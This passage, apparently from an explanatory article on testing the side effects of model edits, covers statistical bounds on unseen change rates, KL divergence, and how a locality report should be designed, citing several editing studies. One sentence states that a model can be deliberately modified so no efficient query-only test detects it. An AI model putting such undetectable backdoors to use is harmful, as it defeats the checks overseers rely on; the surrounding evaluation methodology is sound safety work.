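Suppose an edit changes the output on a fraction $p$ of all requests. The chance that $n$ independent random requests show no change is $(1-p)^n$. The largest $p$ that remains plausible at 95 percent confidence makes this chance 5 percent:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05,\qquad p\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

If 10,000 random prompts produce no changed answers, the true rate of change can still be about 0.03 percent, or 300,000 changed answers for a service that handles a billion requests. Ruling out a rate above one in a million would take about three million prompts with no changes.

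If a single CounterFact edit passes all ten neighborhood prompts, its failure rate on similar prompts could still be as high as 26 percent by the same calculation. That limit assumes the ten prompts are independent. Three questions about François Bayrou are not, so the failure rate could be even higher. Averaging over thousands of edits gives a precise estimate of how a method performs in general, but it can't show whether any one edit has side effects.

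The bound also holds only for the distribution from which the prompts were drawn. Suppose one request in 100,000 concerns facts close to the edit, and the edit breaks all of these requests. A random sample of 10,000 requests has about a 90 percent chance of containing none of them. Sampling only requests about those facts would expose the problem, if the tester knows which facts they are.

A sample that shows no changes is even weaker evidence that the average KL divergence is small. The divergence has no upper limit, so one very large change on an untested input could make the average large, however many tested inputs had a divergence of zero.

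The changes discussed so far are accidental. Under cryptographic assumptions, someone can also deliberately modify a model in ways that no efficient test can detect by only querying the model.

### What would a convincing locality report contain?

A convincing report would start by stating which outputs should change, which should stay the same and which the developers left undecided. The developers should write this down before making the edit, so that they aren't tempted to reclassify an unwanted change as a ripple effect.

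The test inputs should range from near the edit to far from it, with near and far inputs scored separately. For the Darrieux edit, near inputs include other facts about her, the native languages of other French actors, and questions about someone else in a conversation that has already mentioned her. Far inputs include ordinary user requests, computer code and text in other languages. CLaRE or a similar score can be used to find more facts to test by identifying those the model represents much like the edited one, and a random sample can catch some of what the score misses.

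For each input, developers should compare both models' full next-token distributions and have each model write a complete answer with the settings users will have. The median divergence, the 99th-percentile divergence and the share of answers whose meaning changed are together more informative than an average alone.

Hakimi and colleagues came close to this design when they tested their method for suppressing memorized passages. They first checked that the model reproduced each passage. Of the 6,831 candidates that teacher forcing had flagged in OLMo-7B, only 634 passed this check, which made the model generate the text itself and also required a closer match. They then measured side effects on other contexts that call for the same tokens, on random contexts using KL divergence, on Wikipedia text, and on three benchmarks.

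They also edited randomly chosen neurons as a control. Comparing an edit with a random change of the same size in the same place helps separate the damage caused by that particular edit from the damage caused by disturbing the model at all. Running the original model twice and comparing its outputs is also useful, because rounding can make them differ.

Locality scores should be reported with success rates from the same test, because an edit that changes nothing gets a perfect locality score. After GRACE made 1,000 successive QAEdit edits to Llama-3-8b, its locality was 100 percent, but only 2 percent of its edits worked in realistic use. In the word-overlap test by Xiong and colleagues, AlphaEdit disturbed other answers less than fine-tuning did, but it barely changed the answers it was supposed to edit.

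A comparison is fairer when the methods are adjusted to edit about equally well. Jeong and colleagues compared KLOD this way with a variant that used ordinary cross-entropy with a stopping point. KLOD scored 47 percent on generalization and 45 percent on locality, while the variant scored 46 percent and 38 percent.

If a developer plans to make many edits, the tests should cover that many, check the model at several points along the way, and try more than one editing order. No single score is enough to track the model's decline. When Jeong and colleagues used FT-M to make successive CounterFact edits to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the benchmark average fell from 55 before editing to 15 after 1,000 edits, then rose to 32 after 3,000, even though almost none of the edits still worked by then.
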